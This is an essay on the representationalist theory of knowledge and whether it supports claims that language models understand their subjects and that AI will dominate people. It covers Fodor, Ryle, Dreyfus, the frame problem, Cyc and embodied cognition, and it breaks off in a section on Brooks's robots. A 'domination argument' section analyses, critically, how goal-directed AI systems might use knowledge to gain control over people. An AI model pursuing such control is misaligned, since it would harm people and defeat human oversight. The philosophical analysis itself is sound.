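# The Representationalist Theory of Knowledge and Its Influence on Estimates and Fears of AI

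## What the representationalist theory of knowledge says

The representationalist theory of knowledge is the view that to know something is to have an accurate internal representation of it and to be able to use that representation. Philosophers developed it as an account of human thought, and computer scientists adopted it in the twentieth century when they began to build machines that reason. Two conclusions about artificial intelligence now seem to depend on it. The first is that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, understand the subjects they write about. The second is that AI systems will come to know more than people and will dominate them as a result, unless somebody prevents it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, defends both. Critics reply that the theory is wrong about what knowledge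 is, and some of them blame it for inflated estimates and fears of AI.

A representation is an inner state that stands for something, that a system uses because it stands for that thing, and that can be wrong about it. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes how cognitive scientists posit such states. When they try to explain how a human, an animal or an artificial system manages some task, they find it useful to suppose that something inside the system stands for something else, often outside it. For example, suppose a driver knows that the bridge on her usual road has closed. She turns off a mile early because some state of her brain stands for the closed bridge. If the bridge reopened overnight and she still turns off early, that state is wrong.

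The general doctrine behind this picture is the representational theory of mind. On this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes it, someone who believes that Elvis is dead stands in a certain relation to a mental representation whose content is that Elvis is dead. Someone who fears or regrets that he is dead stands in a different relation to the same representation. To count as knowledge, a belief must be true, and most philosophers also require good grounds for it or a reliable way of arriving at it. The representationalist can accept any of these conditions, because the theory is about what a knower has when she knows something, not what entitles her to it.

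The strongest form of the theory covers knowing how (skills) as well as knowing that (facts). On this view, a cyclist's skill consists of stored representations, even if she cannot put them into words. Gilbert Ryle and Hubert Dreyfus denied that skills consist of such representations. Many enactivists, who take knowing to be the activity of a living being that maintains itself in its environment, reject the theory for both facts and skills.

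### Two namesakes

"Representationalism" is also the name of a view about conscious experience. Representationalists about experience hold that when a person notices the blueness of a clear sky, the blueness is a property her experience represents the sky as having, and that what the experience is like for her comes down to its representing such properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational theories of consciousness* (2000) distinguishes several theories of this sort, one for each sense of "conscious". A philosopher can accept one of them and still think that most knowledge is skill, or reject them all and still think that knowledge consists of inner representations. Whether a language model has experiences is therefore a separate question from whether it knows anything.

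"Knowledge representation" is a branch of engineering. Its practitioners write facts and rules in a form that a program can search and combine, and they judge a format by how well the program then works. Much of this work was based on the view that intelligence comes from the ability to use large amounts of varied knowledge, rather than from a few general principles, as Goldstein and Papert argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*. That view is not yet a theory of what knowing is. An engineer can build a database of drug interactions without having an opinion about what goes on in a pharmacist's head.

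### From ideas in the mind to numbers in a network

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists Aristotle, the medieval Scholastics, Descartes and Locke among those who held some form of the theory. The account of what the knower stores and what she does with it has changed over the centuries.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke and David Hume both seem to have assumed that the mind represents the world through ideas, which are image-like states that resemble things in the world. A person who has seen gold and a mountain keeps an idea of each, and she can combine them into the idea of a golden mountain, which she has never seen. On this account, using knowledge means calling up, comparing and combining ideas.

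Images turned out to be poor material for thought. George Berkeley objected that an image of a triangle has one particular shape, while a thought about triangles covers them all. Nelson Goodman pointed out that a sitter resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, yet only the portrait represents anything. Images also have trouble expressing logical relations such as "if", "or" and "not". Nobody can draw the thought that if the tenor does not sing, then either someone else will conduct or the theatre will cancel the concert, and leaving something off a map does not express the thought that it isn't there.

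For several decades of the twentieth century, psychologists, especially in the United States, rejected inner representations of any kind. Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, says that behaviourism, which explained conduct by observable stimulus and response alone, dominated from roughly the 1920s to the 1950s. The digital computer, which plainly stored things and operated on them, then did much to revive the idea of inner representations.

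Jerry Fodor gave the revived theory its best-known form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He replaced images with sentences. Thinking, he argued, takes place in a mental language, which philosophers call Mentalese, with words that combine into sentences whose meaning depends on the words and on their arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives his analysis of belief as a biconditional:

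A person believes that p if and only if some representation in her mind has the meaning that p, and she believes* that representation.

The starred verb names a psychological relation that science has not yet specified. It is whatever role a sentence plays in someone's mind when she draws conclusions from it and, together with her desires, acts on it. Philosophers often say that the sentence is in her "belief box". A person therefore stores a set of mental sentences and uses them by drawing inferences from them. If her belief box holds the Mentalese for "whales are mammals" and for "Moby Dick is a whale", a mechanical process can add "Moby Dick is a mammal". In Fodor's version, the process responds only to the form of the sentences, as a calculator responds to the form of numerals, but with well-chosen rules it still leads from truths to truths. This was a large part of the theory's appeal,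 because it showed how a physical thing could reason without a little reasoner inside it.

Two cases forced Fodor to qualify the analysis. Almost everyone believes that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but hardly anyone had a sentence to that effect in her head before reading this one. Fodor replied that his analysis applies only when a belief plays a role in a person's reasoning. Daniel Dennett supplied the second case, in which a programmer said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for beating the program, although nothing in its code explicitly represented this. Fodor's defenders answer that rules can be implicit in how a system works, and that the theory requires an explicit representation only where the system uses one. This reply is fair, but it means that if much of what a person can be said to know is not explicitly represented,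 how much she knows is not simply a count of what she stores.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, made a similar claim about both machines and minds. Their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined a physical symbol system as containing symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are structures of symbols; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. A shopping list in a household robot would designate the milk if the robot's trip to the fridge varied with what the list contained. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. The robot could interpret a stored recipe, for example, if it could cook from it.

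Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence, people included, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system (necessity), and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence (sufficiency). They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and insisted that evidence could refute it. The sufficiency claim is the one that bears on machines, and someone can hold it while doubting that human brains work the same way.

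Brian Cantwell Smith, then a doctoral student at MIT, stated the assumption in its most general terms, in a passage reproduced in Rapaport (2004), *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*. Smith wrote that any mechanically embodied intelligent process will contain structures that meet two conditions. First, outside observers naturally take the structures to express, in propositions, the knowledge that the whole process exhibits. Second, however observers interpret them, the structures play "a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge. On this view, an intelligent process stores a set of statement-like structures whose form drives its behaviour.

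The two conditions separate the meaning that observers give to symbols from the behaviour that the symbols cause through their shapes. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, argued for analysing the two independently in order to relate them coherently afterwards. Someone who doubts that computers know anything can accept the causal condition and say that all the meaning comes from the observers.

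Neural networks pose a problem for every version of the theory that relies on sentences. In the 1980s a group of researchers, the connectionists, began to model the mind with networks of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, unlike a conventional computer, such a network has no central processor and no memory locations in which to write symbols. Each unit's activity depends on the activity of the units connected to it and on the strength of each connection. The network keeps these connection strengths, called weights, from its training and passes activity through them whenever an input arrives. If the network knows that whales are mammals, no single weight need have anything to do with whales. A very large number of weights hold that knowledge jointly, and the same weights also hold much else.

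Researchers disagreed from the start about whether knowledge held in a network's weights still counts as stored representations. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the orderliness of thought is evidence for structured symbols and against networks. Some connectionists wanted networks to replace symbols, and others thought that a network might be the hardware on which symbols run. Language models are networks of this general kind, so the conclusions about AI now depend on the version of the theory that places knowledge in the weights.

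### Why people hold the theory

The plainest reason to accept the theory is that it easily explains error. Suppose Mary walks to the refrigerator for orange juice and finds none. The juice cannot explain her walk, because there was no juice. She went because she thought there was some. According to the theory, she had an inner state that represented juice in the refrigerator, and that state was inaccurate.

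People and animals also deal with things that are absent. A cook plans dinner around ingredients she has yet to buy. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats navigate using cognitive maps, inner states that represent the layout of their surroundings. Behaviourists scorned the idea, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now reports a broad consensus, based on behavioural and neurological evidence, that mammals navigate this way. This is probably the best evidence for any version of the theory, but it concerns maps in rats, which are very different from sentences or from human knowledge of chemistry.

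People can also think endlessly many new thoughts. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on without limit. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect both facts if thoughts are built out of reusable parts. Fodor adapted this reasoning from Noam Chomsky's work on grammar. People infer that language has parts and rules for combining them because speakers can produce endless new sentences, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes how Fodor applied the same inference to thought. A sceptic can answer that nobody ever thinks infinitely many thoughts, so the limitless ability may be only a convenient idealisation that needs no explanation. The second fact is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend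 on an infinite number of thoughts.

These arguments are all inferences to the best available explanation, so they weaken if a rival explains the same facts as well. They also differ in how much of the theory they support. The arguments from error and planning support inner states that can be accurate or inaccurate, but leave their format open. The argument from new thoughts supports representations with parts that combine, but not the claim that the mind computes. None of the arguments shows that knowing consists wholly of representations. A person might need representations to plan a journey and still know how to swim without any.

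### What makes a state a representation

Calling an inner state a representation is easier than explaining what makes it one. William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, ran into this problem as a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when connectionism was new. He kept asking how the units inside a network were supposed to work as representations, and people usually shrugged and said, "what else could they be doing?" His later book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) developed this complaint into what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who posits a representation has to explain how the state serves as one in the physical workings of the system. The explanation has to show that the state's content matters to what the state does, not only where that content comes from.

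The challenge rules out the popular shortcut of calling a state a representation of whatever reliably triggers it. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but nobody thinks that it represents them. Ramsey argues that if every reliable detector counted, the claim that thinking involves representations would amount only to the "remarkably boring thesis" that thinking involves states triggered by particular conditions. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) places two constraints on any answer. First, the standard must not be so low that representations are everywhere, nor so high that it excludes states that scientists have good reason to call representations. Second, the scientific notion should keep some contact with the ordinary one, which covers things like maps, memories and books.

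Comparing a thermostat with a map helps show what might count as a representation. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, closing a switch that starts the heating. The bend varies with the temperature and controls the furnace, but the bending and the switch explain everything the device does. Saying that the strip represents cold adds nothing to the explanation. It is also unclear whether the strip can be wrong. A candle held near it in a freezing room will straighten it, which could be called an error about the room or a correct response to the heat at the strip, and nothing in the thermostat determines which description is right. The device also cannot put the strip in its "cold" position on a warm day to work out what a cold day would require.

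A map does much better, because the distances and angles between its marks correspond to those between places, and a traveller finds her way by relying on that correspondence. She can plan a route at home, away from the streets. If the printer has put a bridge in the wrong place, the map is wrong and she can't cross where she planned to. But a paper map needs a reader. Ramsey asks how something in a brain could do the same job without one. His answer is that the inner structure serves as a model, whose parts stand in for parts of the world and whose arrangement steers the system directly. A rat's cognitive map is the obvious candidate. He thinks the symbols of classical AI programs also pass this test, but that the supposed representations in most connectionist models fail it because they are more like relays than maps. Several philosophers think he dismisses detectors too quickly. His verdict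 also dates from 2007, long before anyone had studied the inner workings of a large language model.

Nicholas Shea has offered a less strict standard. The system must produce some outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback must have stabilised that outcome. The system must also have internal states that correlate with distant features of the world or resemble them in structure, and this relation must help explain how the system produces the outcome. A rat's map easily meets the standard. The thermostat is a borderline case. Its strip correlates with the temperature, and the correlation explains how the device does what its designers wanted, but it has only one response, so there is little robustness to explain. Trained networks have a better claim than the thermostat, since training is a kind of learning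 from feedback.

*Representation Re-construed* makes a stricter proposal. It keeps the idea of representations as detectors but attributes natural representations only to systems that people regard as organisms. A language model would then seem to have none, whatever its internal structure. The proposal fits the habit of attributing representations to frogs but not to thermostats. However, it makes having representations depend on how observers see the system, which may not satisfy someone who wants to find out how a program works.

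The examples so far are states about how things are. Other states are about what to do, and these matter for any claim about a machine's goals. Ward proposes that such a state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. By this test, an aim is a state that stays the same while the means vary. A nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger, but a state in the brain's premotor cortex that leads to grasping represents the grasp, because the fingers used vary with the object and the position of the hand.

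### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network's billions of weights start at random values. A program feeds in a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program then calculates a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is almost zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, on ratings of its own answers, and on mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

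The weights normally stay fixed when somebody uses the model. The network takes in the user's question and computes layers of temporary numbers, called activations, which end in probabilities for the next token. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model produces a command, such as one to search the web, edit a file or send a message. A surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop continues, sometimes for hours. An agent's outputs therefore take effect outside the conversation. The weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and run it on many machines at once.

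### The two arguments

The understanding argument has two premises:

- **U1.** To understand a subject is to hold and use accurate representations of it.
- **U2.** Language models hold and use accurate representations of many subjects.
- Therefore language models understand those subjects.

U1 extends the representationalist theory from knowledge to understanding. This is a small extension, because a student can know a list of dates without understanding the war they belong to. A defender of U1 must say that the student lacks representations of how the events are connected. U2 is a claim about particular machines. Whether it is true depends on what experiments find inside them and on how strict a standard one sets for counting something as a representation. A critic can reject the theory and still grant that the models contain representations, or accept the theory and deny that they do.

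The domination argument is longer:

- **D1.** Knowledge is content that can be copied.
- **D2.** Digital systems copy and pool this content far faster than people do, so they will hold far more of it.
- **D3.** More knowledge gives more power.
- **D4.** Systems with goals will use that power to gain control.
- Therefore such systems will dominate people, unless people prevent it.

Only D1 draws on the theory, and the theory alone does not establish it. In Fodor's version, a representation is a type that can occur many times, as the same sentence can occur in many books, so two knowers can have the very same content. This does not mean that the content can be transferred between them. Nobody can copy a surgeon's knowledge from her brain into a student's, although on the theory both brains hold representations. Language models are easy to copy because their weights are a file, and D2 rests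 on this fact about digital hardware. D3 and D4 concern power and goals. A person could fully accept Fodor's theory or Newell and Simon's and still have no view on either claim, since a library can hold more knowledge than any of its readers without having goals or seeking power.

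## Skill and tacit knowledge as objections to the theory

A person can know many truths about an activity and still be bad at it. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this observation the basis of his attack on the intellectual tradition. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player telling a stupid one every rule, tactic and maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he may still play badly because he cannot see which maxim fits the position or cannot work out how to apply it.

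### Ryle's regress

Ryle's opponent, whom he called the intellectualist, holds that people act intelligently by first considering a proposition about what to do. Ryle argued that this leads to an infinite regress:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a proposition about how to do it, and considers it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself an act, which people do well or badly. The chess player may call to mind a maxim about endgames when he should be protecting his king.
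3. By the supposition, he can consider the right maxim intelligently only if he first considers another proposition, about which maxims to consider and when.
4. Considering that proposition is also an act, so it requires a third proposition, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could therefore begin to act intelligently. People plainly do, so the supposition is false.

Ryle adapted another version of the argument from Lewis Carroll. Suppose a pupil accepts that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale, but does not see that Moby Dick must be a mammal. His teacher adds that if those two statements are true, then Moby Dick is a mammal. The pupil writes this down and still draws no conclusion. More statements of this sort won't help him. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference, which is a skill.

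Critics of the regress usually attack its first assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports an example from Carl Ginet, who pointed out that someone leaving a room shows she knows that turning the knob opens the door simply by turning it, without needing to think of the proposition. If factual knowledge can guide an act without first being considered, the regress never starts.

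Computers work this way. A processor carries out its basic instructions because of how engineers wired its circuits, without looking up further instructions on how to follow them. In Fodor's version of the theory, a mechanical process likewise draws conclusions from mental sentences by their form, so the regress does not refute it. The regress does rule out the view that knowledge consists only of stored statements, because a system must be able to do some things without consulting any.

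Julia Tanney, who defends Ryle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks this answer avoids the question. If a mechanism automatically brings up the appropriate maxim, the mechanism's success remains unexplained, and she asks why anyone should then posit the maxim. *Problems with Intellectualism* likewise argues that automatic mechanisms cannot give the intellectualist an adequate account of skilled action. The demand for an explanation is fair, but a mechanism and a stored item can each explain part of a skilled action. A chess program runs the same code in every game, but its moves depend on its record of where the pieces stand, and corrupting that record makes it play badly.

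### Is skill a kind of factual knowledge, or the reverse?

For decades most philosophers followed Ryle in keeping knowing how and knowing that apart. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is simply a species of knowing that. In the simplified form that *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* gives, their analysis comes to this:

Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is a method she knows to be a way for her to ride one, and she grasps this fact under a practical mode of presentation.

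Part of the case for this view comes from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" means that Mary knows a fact that answers the question "Where can she find one?", and "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same construction. The evidence is weaker outside English. Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something, and that verb never takes a question or a statement of fact as its object.

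The analysis relies heavily on the idea of a practical mode of presentation. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone doing the crawl and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim." The beginner now knows the fact, but she still can't swim. Defenders of the analysis reply that she knows it only by observation, whereas a swimmer knows it practically. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this reply does not solve the problem, and other critics suspect that "practically" just means "in the way that people who know how to swim know it".

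Carlotta Pavese has tried to give the phrase some independent content by comparing a practical representation to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can already carry out, so a system that represents the task this way can also do it. If she is right, a knower could store a skill after all, but only a knower with the same basic operations could use it. For example, someone who cannot yet kick could not use a description of the crawl in terms of kicks and strokes.

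Evidence from amnesia supports Ryle against the claim that skill is knowledge of facts, but much less against the claim that skill consists of representations. Surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue from a patient known as H.M. to relieve his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form no new memories of facts or events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he still got better, over ten trials, at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved without remembering new facts about the task, but somebody had to tell him what it was at the start of each trial, so his performance also drew on factual knowledge. The improvement may have consisted of changes in motor representations, which are inner states that stand for movements and their results.

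Ryle also argued that factual knowledge depends on skill. Suppose a man can still recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle would say that he no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley, because he has it only as a museum has its exhibits, instead of having it ready for use, as in a workshop.

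In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington develop this thought into a full reduction of knowing-that to knowing-how, the reverse of Stanley and Williamson's. On their account, the driver who knows that the bridge has closed knows how to represent the closure, ground that representation in the fact, store traces of it, and use it to guide her actions when needed. They confine the account to the basic empirical knowledge that most animals have, and leave scientific theories for later work.

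Their version of Ryle's priority claim still depends on inner representations, which they think a century of neuroscience supports. For example, each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. The visual system receives no signal from that spot, so it extrapolates from the surrounding area to represent what might be there. Piccinini and Hetherington admit that sentences describe such states badly, since most neural representations cannot enter into logical inferences. A philosopher can thus agree with Ryle that skill comes first but reject his suspicion of inner representations. The debate over which kind of knowledge is basic doesn't decide whether knowledge consists of representations, but Ryle's emphasis on use does constrain the theory, because it implies that an accurate inner state counts as knowledge only if the system can use it.

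### What people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used the term tacit knowledge for what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, and Polanyi worked out the rule they follow. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a turn only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner, who could not do the calculation quickly enough to stay upright.

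Polanyi could state the rule that the cyclist follows but cannot put into words. Harry Collins, a sociologist, divides tacit knowledge according to whether anyone could ever make it explicit. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) explains that Collins thinks inquiry can in principle make explicit both what an apprentice picks up from a master and bodily knowledge, such as balance. But he thinks no algorithm can capture knowledge that belongs to a society. Knowing how close to stand to a stranger would be an example.

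Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, developed the most influential argument against the AI of his time from similar material. He argued that every practical rule holds only in normal circumstances, and that recognising those circumstances takes skill. Suppose a restaurant gives its robot waiter the rule "clear the plate when the diner has finished". Some diners finish without eating everything, and others leave the table to take a telephone call but intend to return. The manager adds that a knife and fork laid side by side mean the diner has finished, but a child may put them down that way by accident. Each new rule needs a judgement about when it applies. A human waiter can make these judgements because he has spent years around people eating, and Dreyfus thought no list of rules could supply this background.

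Dreyfus also held that someone absorbed in skilled activity does not represent the world as something separate from her at all. He based this bigger claim largely on what skilled activity feels like, which is poor evidence about inner mechanisms because representations can go unnoticed, as a rat's cognitive map presumably does.

### The frame problem

AI researchers had run into a related difficulty on their own. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which arises when a programmer uses logic to tell a machine what its actions will change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules:

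- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is in position p.

A red object is in the house. The machine paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden, but the rules for painting and moving prove only that the object is in the garden. They don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. The programmer has to add what researchers call frame axioms, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

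The number of frame axioms grows roughly as the number of actions multiplied by the number of facts, because most actions leave most facts unchanged. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts has 100,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes five facts on average, 500 pairs describe effects, and the programmer needs a frame axiom for each of the other 99,500. Adding one fact, such as whether the hall light is on, can require up to 100 more axioms.

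Researchers wanted to replace all of these with the default assumption that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic cannot express this default, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But if the robot learns that it has moved the object into a pot of paint, it has to withdraw the conclusion that the colour stayed the same. After years of work on logics that allow such withdrawals, researchers have more or less solved the technical problem. In the example, about 500 statements of effects and one default would then be enough, instead of 100,000 statements.

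Philosophers took up a wider problem about relevance. A robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot should update the spoon's position too, but it can hardly check every fact it has stored each time it moves an arm, so it needs to check only the relevant ones. Which facts are relevant depends on the context. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, and wipe the shelf underneath, which matters if it is cleaning. A programmer could list what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to identify which context it was in, and it could do so only by picking out the relevant features. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts", and it has the same structure as Ryle's regress.

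Fodor took the difficulty just as seriously, even though he was the main defender of mental sentences. He thought that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else, and that this was a fundamental barrier to explaining belief formation as computation. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, replied that people overlook consequences too, so a robot can be intelligent without considering everything. That is true, but it leaves open how the robot should decide what to ignore. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to the original puzzle. He is right at least that the arithmetic doesn't support those objections, since a default rule removes the need for the 99,500 axioms without settling how to determine what is relevant.

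### Cyc and the representation problem

In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write common sense down in a comprehensive database of everyday facts that people rarely state. After 40 years of work, it held 25 million entries. Peter Denning, a computer scientist, considers it a failure. The publisher's announcement of his book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes his view that Cyc never supplied enough common sense to turn expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists, into real experts. He infers that much of what makes people experts is something they cannot state in propositions.

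Denning, a critic of the whole approach, infers more from Cyc's shortfall than it shows. The shortfall is good evidence against trying to build an expert out of written facts. But 25 million entries may have been too few, or the program may have been bad at finding the ones it needed. The second explanation is Dreyfus's problem of relevance, and if it is right, what Cyc lacked may not have been knowledge that can't be stated.

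In *Turing's Mistake* (copyright 2027), Denning starts from what he calls the representation problem. A computer can process only what someone or something has encoded in a physical form it recognises. Tacit knowledge resists such encoding, he argues, so computers cannot have it. He lists five areas of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and social and historical culture. A virtuoso violinist, for example, cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music. According to the announcement, Denning concludes that language models manipulate words without understanding them, and that making the models larger won't give them the knowledge that people absorb from a culture.

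He opposes the idea that machines can hold human knowledge, but he has his own fears about AI. He expects networks of AI agents to develop an intelligence that is below the human level but could still cause severe problems, and he considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

### Abilities that nobody wrote down

Ryle's and Dreyfus's objections and the frame problem all concern explicit statements and rules. But Dreyfus (1991) recognised two rival programmes in AI, both dating from the 1950s. One used computers to build a formal representation of the world by means of logic. The other used them to simulate neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Language models descend from the second.

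Recognising faces was among Polanyi's favourite examples of tacit knowledge. Engineers now train networks to do it from labelled photographs, although nobody has ever stated the rule for it. Language models learn habits of usage in much the same way. English speakers write "a lovely little old clock" and hardly ever "an old little lovely clock", though few could explain why. A model trained on their sentences learns the order because writing shows the patterns of the writer's skill, whether or not anyone has described them.

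The inference from "nobody can state it" to "no machine can have it" therefore fails, and Denning's representation problem depends on it. He half concedes this, since he expects neural networks to form a tacit knowledge of their own: "Machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs." The violinist is a harder case than the clock, but the difficulty is one of data and equipment. Written text contains very little about the pressure of a bow, so a network would have to learn from something else, such as recordings of movement, and would need a robot to play the instrument. Lowney asks whether self-driving cars prove Dreyfus and Collins wrong and answers "Not really", because they did identify important skills. The cars show that a machine can drive through traffic without a human body, but not that it has the social knowledge that Collins placed beyond any algorithm.

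Dreyfus's regress of contexts is also a much weaker objection to networks, because a network has no list of sentences to update and does not consult a rule to find out which context it is in. If someone asks a current language model where the spoon is after the robot has moved the cup, the model will normally answer that the spoon is still in the cup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers argue the frame problem also arises for networks, and a network may well misjudge what matters in circumstances unlike its training. Testing can show how often this happens, but the regress argument does not prove that it must.

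Ryle's distinction between possessing a truth and being able to use it still holds. A model might recite a maxim perfectly and fail to apply it, as the chess player did, so the number of true sentences it can produce is a poor measure of what it knows. The success of learning doesn't prove the representationalist right either. A network that recognises faces may contain states that work like maps, or only what Ramsey would call relays, and researchers have to look inside it to find out.

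Learning also changes the case for D1, the premise that knowledge is content that people can copy. Ryle thought that a teacher can pass on a truth by stating it but can develop a skill in a pupil only through training. This is true of people, but anyone who has a network's weights can copy all its abilities, including those that nobody can describe. The copy needs suitable equipment, since a controller trained on one robot may be useless on another. Copying the weights also does not give the skill to a human user, a limit that researchers have examined in a laboratory trial with novices. Still, copying an ability requires only copying the mechanism behind it, whether or not that mechanism contains representations. Someone who rejects the representationalist theory can therefore accept most of what the domination argument needs from D1.

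Dreyfus also argued that computers are not in the world, an objection that does not depend on rules. *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* revives this claim while acknowledging that deep learning might seem to have made his argument about tacit knowledge obsolete. A waiter learns his trade among people he can please or offend, and he can lose his job, whereas a language model learns from what such people have written. Better training methods do not answer this objection, because it concerns what kind of thing can have knowledge. For it to succeed, a critic has to show that having a body and something to lose is part of knowing, and not just how humans happen to learn.

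## Embodied and enactive accounts of knowing

Embodied cognition is a research programme in psychology, philosophy and robotics whose members agree on little except that cognitive scientists have neglected the body. Shapiro (2007), in *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, conceded that it is hard to say much about the programme beyond the vague claim that bodies matter to thinking. Some members keep inner representations in their theories and others want to do without them, so saying that thinking is embodied is not in itself an objection to the representationalist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* distinguishes three claims: conceptualization, replacement and constitution.

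Conceptualization is the claim that an organism's body limits the concepts it can acquire, so that creatures with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued for it from metaphor. A parent might explain an election to a child by comparing it to a race. Lakoff and Johnson thought such comparisons eventually rest on concepts people get directly from having a body, such as up and down, and that "up" would mean nothing to a spherical creature floating in space. A representationalist can accept all of this, because a concept may owe its content to the body and still be an inner representation. Alvin Goldman even defines thinking as embodied when the brain reuses representations of the body, such as those that control the hand, for another task, such as understanding the word "pick".

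Constitution is the claim that the body, and perhaps some of its surroundings, is part of the system that thinks. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Constitution is also compatible with representations, since the entries in Otto's notebook are representations.

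Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that the body and its surroundings cause thinking without being part of it. Warm air bends the strip in a thermostat, but the air is not part of the strip. In one experiment, children were better at working out a quarter of eight when they could move pieces of a pie than when they could only look at them. The pieces helped the children, but this doesn't make them part of a child's mind.

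*Embodied Cognition* (Dove 2021), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in November 2026, distinguishes two defences of constitution. The first appeals to coupling, the continuous influence of brain, body and surroundings on each other. The thermostat example challenges this defence. The second appeals to parity, the principle that a process that would count as remembering if it happened entirely inside the head should also count when part of it happens in a notebook. Parity is the better argument, but it gives little support to the view that knowing requires a living body, because a notebook is not alive and, if only the role of a process matters, a computer could play that role too.

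Only replacement contradicts the representationalist theory. Replacement is the claim that scientists should stop explaining intelligent behaviour by symbols, representations and inference, and instead explain it by how a body interacts with its surroundings.

### Robots without maps

In the early 1980s, a typical mobile robot built an internal model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved. This was slow, and the model was out of date as soon as somebody moved a chair. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, instead built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each of which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one made it head for something it had detected. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no layer kept a central description of the room.

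In the late 1980s, Brooks's group built Herbert, a robot that collected empty soda cans from offices. When its sensors picked out a can-like shape, Herbert drove up to it. Its arm started to reach once the wheels had stopped, and its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Each part could detect what the others had done, so they sent each other no messages. If someone put a can in its hand, Herbert would take it, even though it had not been looking for a can there.

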